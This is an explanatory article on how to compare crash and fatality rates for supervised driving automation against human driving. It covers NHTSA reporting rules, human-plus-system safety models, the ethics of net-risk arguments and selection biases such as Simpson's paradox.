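# Measuring the safety of a human plus automation against a human alone, and what fatality rates can show

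## Driving automation and how road safety is counted

Driving automation is equipment that steers a vehicle, controls its speed, or does both, for long stretches. Millions of cars now have a version that does both while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to intervene. A crash in such a car is an outcome of the driver and the system together, whichever made the mistake. Finding out whether this pair is safer than a human driving alone mostly means comparing crashes or deaths per mile. That comparison is only as reliable as the counts of crashes and miles behind it, and in the United States both counts have large gaps.

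### Who does what

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) gives short definitions in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A Level 1 system helps with steering or speed, but not both at once. A Level 2 system can control both together, but the driver must stay fully engaged. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some circumstances, but a human must be ready to take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system needs no such human within its limits, such as a particular city or kind of weather, and anyone on board is a passenger. A Level 5 system has no such limits.

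Levels 2 and 4 matter most for crash statistics. Level 2 is the supervised automation found in private cars. Robotaxis use Level 4, which is called driverless operation when no human driver is in the vehicle.

According to *Article 39*, Tesla's safety case for approval in Europe, the company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) changes lanes, takes highway exits, handles roundabouts and turns at intersections. The driver is still responsible at all times for watching the surroundings and stepping in. Cabin sensors monitor the driver's attention. If it lapses, the car gives escalating warnings, then slows to a stop if the driver still does not respond.

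That system is Level 2 despite its range because the manufacturer assigns the level by deciding how the human and the system should divide the work. In the words of the SAE standard, which Tesla quotes, the levels "do not specify or imply hierarchy in terms of relative merit". A very capable system stays at Level 2 as long as its manufacturer requires a human to supervise it, while a modest one that drives slowly along a single route can be Level 4. A low crash rate among Level 2 cars also does not show that the software could drive alone, since the drivers may have caught many of its mistakes.

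Level 4 cars sometimes have human supervisors too. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, explains that companies may put a driver behind the wheel during development and testing. The robotaxi company Waymo publishes mileage only for trips with nobody in the driver's seat, so crashes with a test driver on board should be counted separately.

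### Events and exposure

A crash rate is the number of events divided by exposure, the amount of activity in which they could have happened. On the roads, the usual measure of exposure is vehicle miles travelled. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates 36,640 deaths over about 3,324 billion miles, which is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, or one death for every 91 million miles. The rate in 2024 was 1.19, and the only annual rate on record below the 2025 estimate is 1.08, in 2014.

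The agency estimates 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). The fair comparison is with the first half of 2025, when the rate was 1.05, rather than with all of 2025, when it was 1.10, because the second half of every year since 2014 has been deadlier per mile than the first. Comparing the two first halves shows a much smaller improvement. A single quarter can make the improvement look even larger than the full-year comparison does, since NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate for the first three months of 2026 at 0.99.

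The fatality rate also depends on which deaths are counted. The National Safety Council (NSC), a non-profit that keeps its own tally, reported a rate of 1.12 for the same half-year, about a tenth above the federal figure, in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026). NHTSA counts deaths within 30 days of a crash on a public road, while NSC counts motor-vehicle deaths within a year and includes those off public roads. Anyone who wants automation to look good against human drivers can gain about ten percentage points by choosing NSC's figure as the baseline for human driving.

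Even a consistent national rate averages over very different kinds of driving. NHTSA estimates that in 2025 Rhode Island had 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles and New Mexico had 1.59. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) reports that 38% of those killed in 2024 were motorcyclists, pedestrians, cyclists and others outside an enclosed vehicle. A death rate that left out the people a car hits would not be comparable with the national one.

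### The ladder of outcomes

Crashes can be ranked by severity, from any contact at all, even a scraped bumper, up to a death. In between are crashes that are reported to the police, require a tow truck, set off an airbag or injure someone. These categories overlap, and an injury does not always come with an airbag or a tow truck, but more severe crashes are generally rarer.

The table gives US figures for 2024. Most of the counts come from NHTSA's overview. The tow-away count comes from NHTSA's *Overview of the 2024 Crash Investigation Sampling System* (2025), and the widest count, which includes unreported crashes, is an NSC estimate. The rates are the counts divided by the 3,294 billion miles Americans drove that year.

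| Outcome, United States, 2024 | Number | Per 100 million miles |
|---|---:|---:|
| All crashes, including unreported ones | 13,100,000 | 398 |
| Police-reported crashes | 6,180,241 | 188 |
| Police-reported crashes with a towed passenger vehicle or a hurt non-motorist | 2,879,549 | 87 |
| Police-reported injury crashes | 1,676,700 | 51 |
| Fatal crashes | 36,297 | 1.10 |
| Deaths | 39,254 | 1.19 |

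The rate for all crashes is about 360 times the rate for fatal ones, so a claim that some group of cars "crashes less" means very little unless it is clear which row it refers to. A group can also have a lower rate than others in one row and a higher rate in another. For example, if a system prevents many low-speed bumps in traffic but occasionally fails to brake for a stopped truck on a highway, its users could have fewer police-reported crashes than other drivers but more deaths.

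Two organisations can also define the same category of crash differently. NSC estimates 3.4 million injury crashes in 2024, twice the federal number, because it counts injuries for which people sought medical advice, whether or not the police knew about them.

Crashes not reported to the police are the largest gap in the record of human driving. Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, estimated that the United States had 14.2 million crashes in 2019, and that drivers did not report about 60% of those that damaged only property or 32% of those that injured someone. Teoh and colleagues, citing that work, put the unreported share of all crashes at over half. The missing injury crashes are mostly minor or moderate. Under-reporting hardly affects the count of deaths, because NHTSA takes a census of fatal crashes but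 estimates less severe ones from a sample of police reports.

Minor crashes are common enough to give a stable rate quickly, but nobody knows how many there are. Deaths are well counted but very rare in any one fleet of cars, so a stable fatality rate takes much longer to establish.

Airbag deployment is a popular compromise. A sensor fires the airbag, so the event does not depend on anyone's decision to call the police, and investigators can easily identify it in both company reports and police files. However, Teoh and colleagues point out that using it gives a much smaller sample. They are warier of tow-aways as a measure for robotaxis, because a Level 4 car often has expensive sensors in exposed places, and a knock that would leave a family car drivable can disable it.

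### The Standing General Order

Before 2021, NHTSA had few timely sources of data on crashes involving automation, and the data it received varied by manufacturer. That year it issued the Standing General Order, which requires the manufacturers and operators it names to report certain crashes. NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, gives the order's purpose as finding safety defects. The order was not designed to measure how automated cars compare with human drivers, and its data are poorly suited to that comparison.

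A crash falls under the Order if the automation was on at any moment from 30 seconds before the crash began until it was over. Under NHTSA's definition, even an unsuccessful attempt to switch the system on counts. The window is useful because a driver may grab the wheel a second before impact, and that crash would be classified as manual driving if only the instant of collision counted. A drawback is that the window also includes some crashes where the human had been driving alone for most of the 30 seconds.

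What a company must report depends on the level of automation. For Level 2 cars, the company must file a report within five days of learning of a crash in which someone was killed or taken to hospital, an airbag went off, or a "vulnerable road user" such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist was hit. The same rule applies to "automated driving systems", the Order's term for Levels 3 to 5, but it also covers crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Companies running automated driving systems must also file monthly reports of less serious crashes.

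NHTSA narrowed the monthly reports from 16 June 2025. The law firm Sidley explains in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that the previous version covered every crash inside the 30-second window, even a light touch. Now the likely damage must exceed $1,000, although lesser damage still counts if the automated vehicle was the only one in the crash or if it struck another vehicle or an object. The change mainly excluded minor damage from other road users running into automated cars, so a fall in the number of reports after that date does not necessarily mean that driving has improved.

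The older reports include many incidents that a human driver would not have reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues reviewed the Level 4 reports from July 2021 to December 2024. The 1,692 records covered 977 separate incidents, because companies filed updates and two companies sometimes reported the same crash. The researchers removed incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash (one car had scraped its underside turning into a parking lot), along with two that lacked a usable description. That left 736. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of these to the police, though they acknowledge that this judgement is subjective. Even if the true share were double that, most of the reports would have no counterpart in the police data on human drivers, and a raw comparison would make the robotaxis look far worse than they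 are.

Crashes involving Level 2 cars, by contrast, tend to be under-reported. Most of these cars belong to private owners, and a manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. Some cars send detailed data to the manufacturer almost at once, while others send little or nothing. NHTSA cautions that a company with good data links may therefore report more crashes than a rival simply because it learns of more of them. Consumer Reports complained in *Transportation department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that the 2025 revision did little about under-reporting by companies.

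A more basic limitation of the Order is that it yields no denominator, because companies need not disclose how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that crash counts without mileage are useful for monitoring but cannot rank one system against another, because a system that covers more miles, or harder ones, has more chances to crash. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Tesla publishes rates based on its own mileage data, but outsiders dispute how it calculates them. Usable mileage exists for only a few operators of automated driving systems, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which therefore compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates.

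### Comparing two rates

With both a count and a denominator for each group, the usual way to compare them is the rate ratio, one group's rate divided by the other's. For US road deaths in 2025 against 2024:

1.10 ÷ 1.19 = 0.92

The 2025 rate was 8% lower. The rate ratio is the first group's rate divided by the second's, so 1 means no difference and anything above 1 means the first group has a higher rate. Tesla calls this measure the "incidence rate ratio", where 0.25 means a rate 75% below the baseline.

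Dividing one rate by another cancels the units, so the ratio doesn't show whether the two rates counted different things. It is easy to mix a rate that counts crashes with one that counts the vehicles involved in them. The 6.18 million police-reported crashes of 2024 involved 10.9 million vehicles, according to the federal figures that NSC reproduces, since most crashes involve more than one. There were 188 crashes per 100 million miles, but the average vehicle was in 332 crashes over that distance. A fleet operator naturally counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so a fleet exactly as safe as the average American vehicle would record 332. Dividing that by the national 188 gives a ratio of 1.77, which makes an ordinary fleet appear 77% more dangerous than everyone else.

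## The case for judging the driver and the automation together

A rate ratio for supervised automation can count either the software's mistakes or crashes. A driver may brake in time when the software fails to detect a pedestrian, or may press the accelerator, override software that has detected her, and kill her. People at risk from a car have reason to care only about whether it hits them, not how well its software drives. On this view, the ratio should count the harm the driver and software cause together, and a system that makes frequent mistakes may still be worth using if its driver catches nearly all of them.

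Most people already accept something similar for learner drivers. The blog post *Safety Drivers for Robocars* compares the people who supervise prototype cars on public roads with the adult who sits beside a teenage learner. Nobody expects the prototype or its supervisor to be perfect, so testing puts the public at some risk, and the post treats the size of that risk as the main issue.

### From control rooms to cars

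The idea of judging a human and a machine together is older than driving automation. Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding cognitive work*, traces it to European research on human-machine systems in the decade before the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Hollnagel and Woods (1999), in *Cognitive systems engineering*, a reprint of their 1983 paper, rejected the view that engineers can break a human-machine system down into mechanical parts. An operator works from a model of how the machine behaves, and the machine's design contains assumptions about the operator. If the two don't match, the system can fail even though the operator and the machine each look sound separately.

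Hollnagel and Woods later called such a combination a "joint cognitive system". Sanderson defines it as a person or intelligent device working with other people or intelligent devices, or with the tools and rules they use. She also says that nobody can understand the work by studying the people, tools and surroundings separately and adding up the results.

In *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods applied this idea in 1985 to expert systems, programs that offered a diagnosis or other solution. Their developers judged them by whether their answers were usually right. The user entered the data, then accepted or rejected the program's answer. Woods proposed defining the system as the human and the machine together, and calling it effective only if the two did better than either could alone. He cited models in which a human decides whether to believe an automated alarm. In those models, the combination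 could do much better than the machine alone, but it could also do worse.

Woods was criticising designers who perfected a machine and left its user with whatever jobs remained. Thirty years later, Fridman (2018) used the same idea to argue for imperfect machines. In *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, he proposed replacing the SAE levels with two categories, shared autonomy and full autonomy. He wrote that full autonomy needs "exceptional" sensors, mapping, perception and control, but only "good" technology for watching and communicating with a driver. He reversed the ratings for shared autonomy, where the sensors, mapping, perception and control need only be "good", meaning that they can leave the hardest 1% of situations for the human to handle.

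Fridman therefore wanted cars to make their flaws obvious to the driver. His prototype at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed the driver what its neural networks detected on the road, so that the driver could learn where they went wrong. It also estimated the driver's glance, mental load and activity 30 times a second. The paper gives no crash results, so it shows that such a car can be built but not that it is safer. Fridman thought it would be much easier to manage a human's trust and attention perfectly than to solve driving perfectly. The difference looks smaller now that companies run taxis with nobody at the wheel.

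Tesla argues to regulators that the driver and the automation should be judged together. In its 2026 Article 39 submission, which asks for exemptions from the international rules on driver assistance, Tesla writes that the safety of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) "cannot be reduced to a singular evaluation" of the manoeuvres the system initiates. It lists driver monitoring, limits that depend on context, driver education and on-screen warnings as further supports, attributes its low collision rates to all of them together, and says that safety is "not contingent on flawless performance".

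If regulators accept that reasoning, they have to examine the driver's supervision as closely as the car's steering. One exemption Tesla requests would let the car begin a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, regardless of what the cabin sensors detect about the driver, even while the car is warning the driver to pay attention. Tesla replies that such warnings rarely come just before a lane change, but the request still weakens the safeguard on which the rest of the argument depends. EU member states may vote on the system, which Tesla now calls "Tesla Assisted Driving", on 15 December 2026, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026).

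### Four comparisons

"Is it safer with the automation?" can mean at least four things, and each needs different data.

| Question | What to compare | Who needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safer to switch the system on? | Engaged miles with manual miles | A driver about to set off |
| Is a car safer for having the feature? | All miles in cars with it and in otherwise similar cars without it | A buyer or an insurer |
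| Do fewer people die because the feature exists? | A society with the feature and the same society without it | A legislator or regulator |
| Could the software drive alone? | The automation with no human and a human driver | A company planning a robotaxi service |

A driver-assistance feature can have a low crash rate while it is on even if the cars that have it crash more often overall. Suppose cars without the feature have 2.0 crashes per million miles. Cars with it have 1.0 when it is on, which is half their miles, and 3.2 when it is off, because their owners have become rusty or careless at manual driving. The crash rate in these cars is less than a third as high with the feature on as with it off, but their overall rate is 2.1, slightly higher than that of cars without it.

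Comparing automated cars with human-driven ones is also misleading if the two groups differ in other equipment. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe a hypothetical fleet of automated cars with a fatality rate 10% below that of human-driven cars. The whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which every car in the fleet has and many older cars lack. Switching on the automation makes these cars more dangerous, but not by enough to cancel the benefit of emergency braking. They call this a "risk subsidy". Comparing each car with the same car driven by a human, with emergency braking still on, avoids this error.

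The total number of deaths depends on how far people drive as well as on the death rate per mile. If a feature cut the death rate per mile by 5% but made driving less tiresome, so that people drove 10% further, deaths would rise by 4.5% (0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045). On the other hand, a feature used mostly by exhausted people who would have driven anyway could save more lives than its average effect suggests. Crash rates for miles driven with the feature engaged cannot show which effect is occurring, because they do not measure what trips people would have made without it.

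Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024) compares crash rates with the company's older Autopilot system on and off, then concludes that it would be "morally indefensible" not to make such systems available to more people. That conclusion concerns a different question, which is what happens to a society when more of its members have the feature. Even if the crash rates were beyond dispute, the conclusion would need further assumptions about how the new users would drive, how much further they would travel and what they would do when the system was off.

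### Errors and catches

A simple model shows how a system that makes many mistakes can belong to a safe pair:

crashes of the pair = automation errors × share the human misses + crashes neither could avert

An "error" here means one that will end in a crash unless the human steps in. The last term covers events such as a tree falling on the car. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, use the same multiplication for prototype cars with a test driver, and suggest that a similar analysis could work for advanced semi-autonomous cars sold to the public.

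The table shows the model applied to two systems. All the numbers are invented and are per million miles. Suppose also that a human driving alone has 1.2 crashes in that distance, 0.3 of them unavoidable.

| | Cruder system | More refined system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dangerous errors | 50 | 10 |
| Share the human catches | 99% | 90% |
| Crashes from missed errors | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Crashes neither could avert | 0.3 | 0.3 |
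| Total for the pair | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Total with the human removed | 50.3 | 10.3 |

The refined system makes a fifth as many errors as the cruder one but causes twice as many crashes, because its driver misses ten times as large a share of its errors. A driver using the cruder system has a third fewer crashes than a human driving alone, while a driver using the refined system has slightly more. Drivers using the refined system would have to catch 95% of its errors to crash as rarely as those using the cruder one. In general, cutting errors by some factor reduces crashes only if the share that drivers miss grows by less than that factor.

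But the cruder system would lose its advantage if its drivers caught 98% of errors instead of 99%. Their crashes would rise from 0.8 to 1.3, the same as with the refined system. A one-point drop in the share of errors caught adds more crashes when a system makes more errors.

None of this is evidence for removing the human. Without a driver, the cruder system would crash about 42 times as often as a person driving alone, and the refined system nearly nine times as often. The pair's crash record also doesn't show how often the software errs. A rate of 0.5 crashes from missed errors could come from 50 errors of which the human caught 99%, or from 0.5 errors of which the human caught none. This is a problem for a company that wants to go driverless, but anyone who only wants to know how safe the pair is can count crashes, which is easier than counting errors that didn't cause one.

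The model leaves out crashes that the human causes by intervening, for example by grabbing the wheel when the car was doing nothing wrong. Those crashes need a separate term. The model also treats all errors as equally easy to catch, when some are harder than others. Strigini (2021), discussing safety monitors in general, points out that the benefit of a monitor depends on which hazardous situations the main system gets into. A driver who is watching the road can usually correct a slow drift towards the edge of the lane, but may be unable to correct a sudden swerve even when watching just as carefully. An update that removed the drifts and left the swerves would therefore lower the share of errors caught, even if drivers behaved exactly as before.

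Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, object more broadly to treating people as components of a system. Their objection is a fair warning about the 99% in the table. The formula is harmless as a record of a past period, when the software made some number of errors and drivers missed some share of them. It becomes misleading when someone multiplies the error rate of this year's software by the catch rate from last year's.

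### Why catching may decline

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the best-known reasons for expecting people to catch fewer errors as automation improves. The paper is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable. They then leave the operator to do whatever they could not work out how to automate, and to check that the automation is working.

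People are bad at that kind of checking. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. She adds that operators will not monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Staging failures to keep operators alert would teach them to distrust the system.

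Drivers may have few dangerous errors to notice. With the invented numbers, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter one about every 20 months with the cruder system and less than once every eight years with the refined one. Smaller mistakes, such as hesitating at a junction, are presumably more common and may keep a driver wary, but these also become rarer as the software improves.

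Bainbridge thought automation also made it harder for operators to deal with a problem once they noticed it. Physical skills, particularly fine control and timing, fade without use. Yet a human usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. Operators in manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the process, while a driver who looks up at a warning has only seconds to do the same.

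Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the situation is out of control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Fridman makes a similar argument for showing drivers what the car perceives. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may require the greatest investment in training the human. Few car owners will ever train in a simulator, as a power company's operators can.

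Woods saw a further difficulty: a supervisor must tell another decision-maker's bad decisions from its good ones and decide how much evidence justifies stepping in. A driver who intervenes at the slightest doubt loses the benefit of the system and may cause trouble by braking unnecessarily, but one who waits for certainty will be too late. Woods also worried that people who are responsible for the outcome but can only accept or reject the machine's output will drift towards always rejecting it or always accepting it.

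Koopman and Osyk reach the same conclusion for test drivers. They write that human performance varies non-linearly with the failure rate, so a supervisor may find it harder to keep a car safe as its software matures. That makes the table's reversal plausible, but it does not show that the reversal happens on real roads. Bainbridge was reasoning from control rooms and laboratory tasks, and a busy street gives a driver far more to look at than a steady dial. Cabin cameras can also detect some lapses of attention. Only measurements of real drivers can show how much the share of errors they catch falls, and whether it falls faster than the number of errors.

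### Fewer deaths, different deaths

If a driver and automation together have fewer deaths per mile than a human alone, it is a separate question whether that justifies putting them on the road. The standard answer comes from Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which concluded that licensing automated systems is unjustifiable unless they promise to reduce harm compared with human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". If the balance is positive, risks that technology cannot avoid are no reason to keep the systems off the road. The Commission was thinking mainly of Levels 4 and 5, but its test is easy to apply to supervised automation by comparing the harm done by the driver and system together with the harm done by the driver alone.

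People who quote the phrase tend to leave out the rest of the document. The same rule puts the protection of individuals above all other utilitarian considerations. A later rule forbids offsetting victims against one another, and says that those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who have no part in creating them. The Commission did allow that programming a car to minimise the number of victims could be justified if it reduced every road user's risk equally. It compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people who can't be identified beforehand. Because the policy lowers everyone's risk, even the people it ends up harming had good reason to want it.

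That reasoning fails if the risk falls for some people and rises for others. Koopman and Widen quote the transport researcher Noah Goodall's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which saves 900 lives overall but may still be unacceptable. Such a shift is easy to miss in the total. Given the mix of US road deaths in 2024, a technology that cut deaths inside enclosed vehicles by 20% and raised all other road deaths by 20% would still lower the total by about 5%.

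This objection is strong because it shares the combined-outcome argument's premise that what matters is the outcome for those at risk. For pedestrians, that means their own risk, and a benefit to people inside cars doesn't compensate them. The natural reply is to judge the driver and the automation together but report outcomes separately for occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and other road users. According to Koopman and Widen, the European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) goes further and recommends that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls. Koopman and Widen support limits of this kind but admit that such limits could reduce the overall safety benefit. The rule also depends on how many categories are used. With enough of them, some group will come out worse, if only by chance, so the categories have to be few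 and chosen in advance.

Koopman and Widen also imagine a technology that halves total deaths but harms only children getting on or off school buses. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining one happens because an automated car rolled through a stop sign. Both would be large improvements by the usual measure but would cause outrage.

Defenders of net risk can call the outrage a mistake, because the children and pedestrians who survived thanks to the technology are just as real as those it killed, even though nobody can name the survivors. New kinds of death are not decisive in themselves. Airbags have killed people too, and the Ethics Commission used them as its comparison. It held that a death from an airbag that inflates improperly remains a wrong, but that the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected to minimise the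 risk. A manufacturer would find it much harder to claim this if the deaths followed a conspicuous pattern, such as all the victims being at school buses, because it would know exactly what to fix.

The right baseline is then the same system with its fixable faults removed, rather than human driving. The cruder system in the table has 0.8 crashes per million miles, against 1.2 for a human alone. Suppose that 0.2 of the 0.8 come from a single fault that a software update would remove. The system is safer than a human even with the fault, but the fault should still be fixed, because the update would lower the rate to 0.6. The Ethics Commission agreed, and made manufacturers responsible for continuing to improve systems they have already delivered, where possible and reasonable.

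The law does not excuse a driver's negligence because of a good overall record. Koopman and Widen write that saving 1,000 lives does not give anyone the right to commit a homicide, and 40 years of perfect driving do not excuse running a red light while drunk. They want courts to hold computer drivers to the same standard of negligence as human ones. American regulators also tend to look for unreasonable risk in particular features rather than in a vehicle's overall record. Tesla had to recall cars whose software did not stop completely at stop signs, regardless of whether the cars were safer than average overall. In a more recent European example, the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's request to lower the cap on how far its supervised system can exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, as Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*.

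The opposing argument is that the perfect should not be the enemy of the good. Koopman and Widen attribute it to a 2017 RAND report, which they read as treating any measurable reduction in deaths as a reason to deploy sooner. The two positions are often compatible, because a company can repair a fault while the cars stay in use. They conflict when the only quick remedy is to switch the system off. If the driver and the automation together are safer than the driver alone, more people will die each week the system is off. A regulator therefore has to decide how much to trust the figures used to show that they are safer.

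Judging the pair by its outcome doesn't settle who is responsible for a particular crash. Manufacturers have an interest in blaming the driver. Koopman and Widen borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame for a machine's failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact. The table shows why this can be unfair, since a driver who misses the only dangerous error in eight years may have done no worse than most people would.

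In its 2024 post, Tesla blames driver misuse for a fatal crash in which a driver using Autopilot ran a stop sign while pressing the accelerator. The driver may well be at fault, but a company that defends its system by citing the combined results of drivers and software has to include the drivers who misuse it. Koopman and Widen ask for something similar when the fault lies outside the car. Their example is a robotaxi fleet that other drivers hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars. All of those crashes would belong in the count, even if the robotaxis were not legally to blame for any of them.

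## How selective use of automation distorts the comparison

Drivers decide when to use supervised automation, and they tend to switch it on for a long stretch of highway and off for a snowy side street. Part of the gap between the crash rates for engaged and manual miles therefore comes from differences in the roads, the weather and the people driving. This is a selection effect, and good mileage data do not remove it. Lin and colleagues point out that dividing crashes by miles corrects the main flaw in raw counts, but that the comparison still depends on where and in what conditions each group drove.

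### A worse system that looks better

Selective use of automation can reverse a comparison as well as exaggerate it. In the invented figures below, a driver with automation has a death rate 20% higher than a human alone, both on highways and on all other roads.

| | Human alone | Driver with automation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deaths per 100 million miles, highways | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Deaths per 100 million miles, other roads | 1.5 | 1.8 |
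| Share of miles on highways | 30% | 90% |
| Deaths per 100 million miles, all roads | 1.20 | 0.72 |

The overall rates are averages, weighted by where each group drives:

human alone: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.20

driver with automation: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.72

Switching on the automation would put anyone in more danger, whichever road they were on, even though it appears to cut deaths by 40% overall (0.72 divided by 1.20 gives a rate ratio of 0.60). The low ratio comes entirely from the highways, where both groups' death rates are a third of what they are elsewhere.

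Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives an example from the demographer Nathan Keyfitz, who used Canadian data from the 1970s. French-speaking families had more children on average than English-speaking ones both in Quebec and in the other provinces, but fewer in Canada as a whole (1.85 against 1.95). The order reversed nationally because families in both language groups were smaller in Quebec, where 85% of the French-speaking families lived but only 6% of the English-speaking ones.

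A reversal is strong evidence of confounding, which means that a third factor (here the type of road) affects both the use of automation and the risk. But confounding doesn't always produce a reversal, as *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) notes. If the automation in the invented example were really 10% safer on every road, the same mix of miles would make it look 55% safer. That claim would be just as inflated, even without a reversal.

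Arah (2008) argues in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox* that statistics alone cannot settle whether to split the figures, because the answer depends on what causes what. Usually a driver is already on a highway before switching the automation on, so splitting by road is correct. But suppose some owners take the highway instead of a back road because the automation works better there. The safer route is then an effect of having the feature, and a regulator who wants to know whether the feature saves lives should count it. A driver deciding whether to switch the automation on should still look at the split figures.

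### What a fair comparison needs

The ideal test would have the same driver cover the same mile at the same moment, once with automation and once without. That is impossible, so every study compares different miles. The comparison is valid only if the two groups of miles have similar conditions and similar drivers, and if drivers use both modes at least sometimes in every condition compared. A crash must also be defined the same way in both groups, the automation should remain one stable product, and using one mode must not change the risk in the other.

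The table describes these requirements using terms from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. The terms are from *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022), applied here to miles instead of people.

| Requirement | Technical term | How driving data can violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Like conditions and drivers | Exchangeability | Drivers engage the system mostly on clear days |
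| Some use of both modes in every condition | Positivity | The system refuses to work in snow |
| Same outcome definition | No differential measurement error | Sensors record the crashes of one group, police officers those of the other |
| Stable software version | Consistency | An update changes how the car drives halfway through the year |
| No spillover between modes | Non-interference | Hours of automation leave the driver drowsy for the manual miles home |

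In practice, engaged and manual miles are never alike overall, so studies rely on a weaker requirement called conditional exchangeability. The two groups need to be alike only among miles of the same kind, such as dry highway miles by middle-aged drivers. Igelström and colleagues warn that analysts cannot fully test assumptions like this with data. Analysts have to defend them with outside knowledge of how people use the system.

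Positivity is easier to check, because anyone with the data can see whether both modes have miles in each condition. Some gaps occur by chance in a small sample and fill as miles accumulate, but others are built into how the system is used. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, uses another team's data to calculate that 99% of the use of Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free supervised system, was on freeways. More data of that kind would provide almost no evidence about how drivers would fare with it on a country lane, and any estimate would be an extrapolation.

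Frequent software updates make the consistency assumption hard to satisfy. Tesla reports that, on cars with its newer computer, highways made up 73% of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) miles in early 2024 and 62% in late 2025. It attributes the shift between the two years to version 13 of the software, released at the end of 2024. Both the product and its use changed, so a change in the crash rate over that period could come from either. Pooling the two years would weight the result toward 2025, which has 82% of the combined miles because mileage grew about 4.5-fold.

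When it is unclear how to define the outcome, a study can use more than one definition. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses two definitions of a police-reportable crash that are meant to bracket the right one. If a result holds under both, the uncertainty about reporting does little to weaken it.

Spillover is awkward because it can turn harm into apparent benefit: if owners grow rusty at manual driving, the automation looks safer by comparison.

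### Roads, weather and light

Road type is the easiest selection effect to see. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) reports that interstates carried 26% of US miles in 2021 but had 10% of the crashes. The crash rate per mile was therefore about 3.2 times as high on all other roads.

The invented figures of 90% and 30% are close to early ones for Tesla's Autopilot. In the 28-car study that Goodall relied on, drivers did 93% of their Autopilot miles and 30% of their manual miles on roads with a speed limit of at least 55 mph. The imbalance looks smaller for Full Self-Driving, which also handles city streets. Tesla says highways accounted for 63% of engaged miles in 2025, and 46% of manual miles in cars with active safety features. The difference is still large on minor local roads, which account for 4% of engaged miles and 11% of manual ones.

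The size of the distortion depends on the kind of crash. Goodall tabulates crashes from a project that recorded 3,500 American drivers in their own cars. Minor crashes were 4.3 times as frequent per mile off freeways as on them. Crashes that were severe or serious enough for a police report were twice as frequent off freeways, while airbag crashes were slightly less frequent there. The airbag figures come from only about nine crashes, so they could easily be chance. But the gap plausibly narrows with severity, since a crash at highway speed does more damage. An analyst should not apply the correction for minor crashes to airbag deployments or deaths.

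The category "highway" also covers roads with very different fatality rates. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* cites figures from Pennsylvania in which state highways without controlled access had 6.5 times the fatality rate of the Pennsylvania Turnpike. If drivers use automation on the turnpike and drive manually on the state highways, a study that counts both as "highway" has barely corrected for road type.

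Weather and light are harder to control for because companies often have not linked them to mileage. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide studies do not control for traffic density, weather, road surface, time of day or complex situations such as unprotected turns and construction zones. It rightly describes its results as associations, not causal estimates, but this seems inconsistent with the same document's claim that the system is "demonstrably safer than manual driving".

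Some of this selection happens without the driver choosing it. Koopman mentions reports that Full Self-Driving switches off in sun glare, which is also difficult for people. The human then drives those miles, and crashes on them count as manual. Goodall makes the same point about features that do not work in rain or snow.

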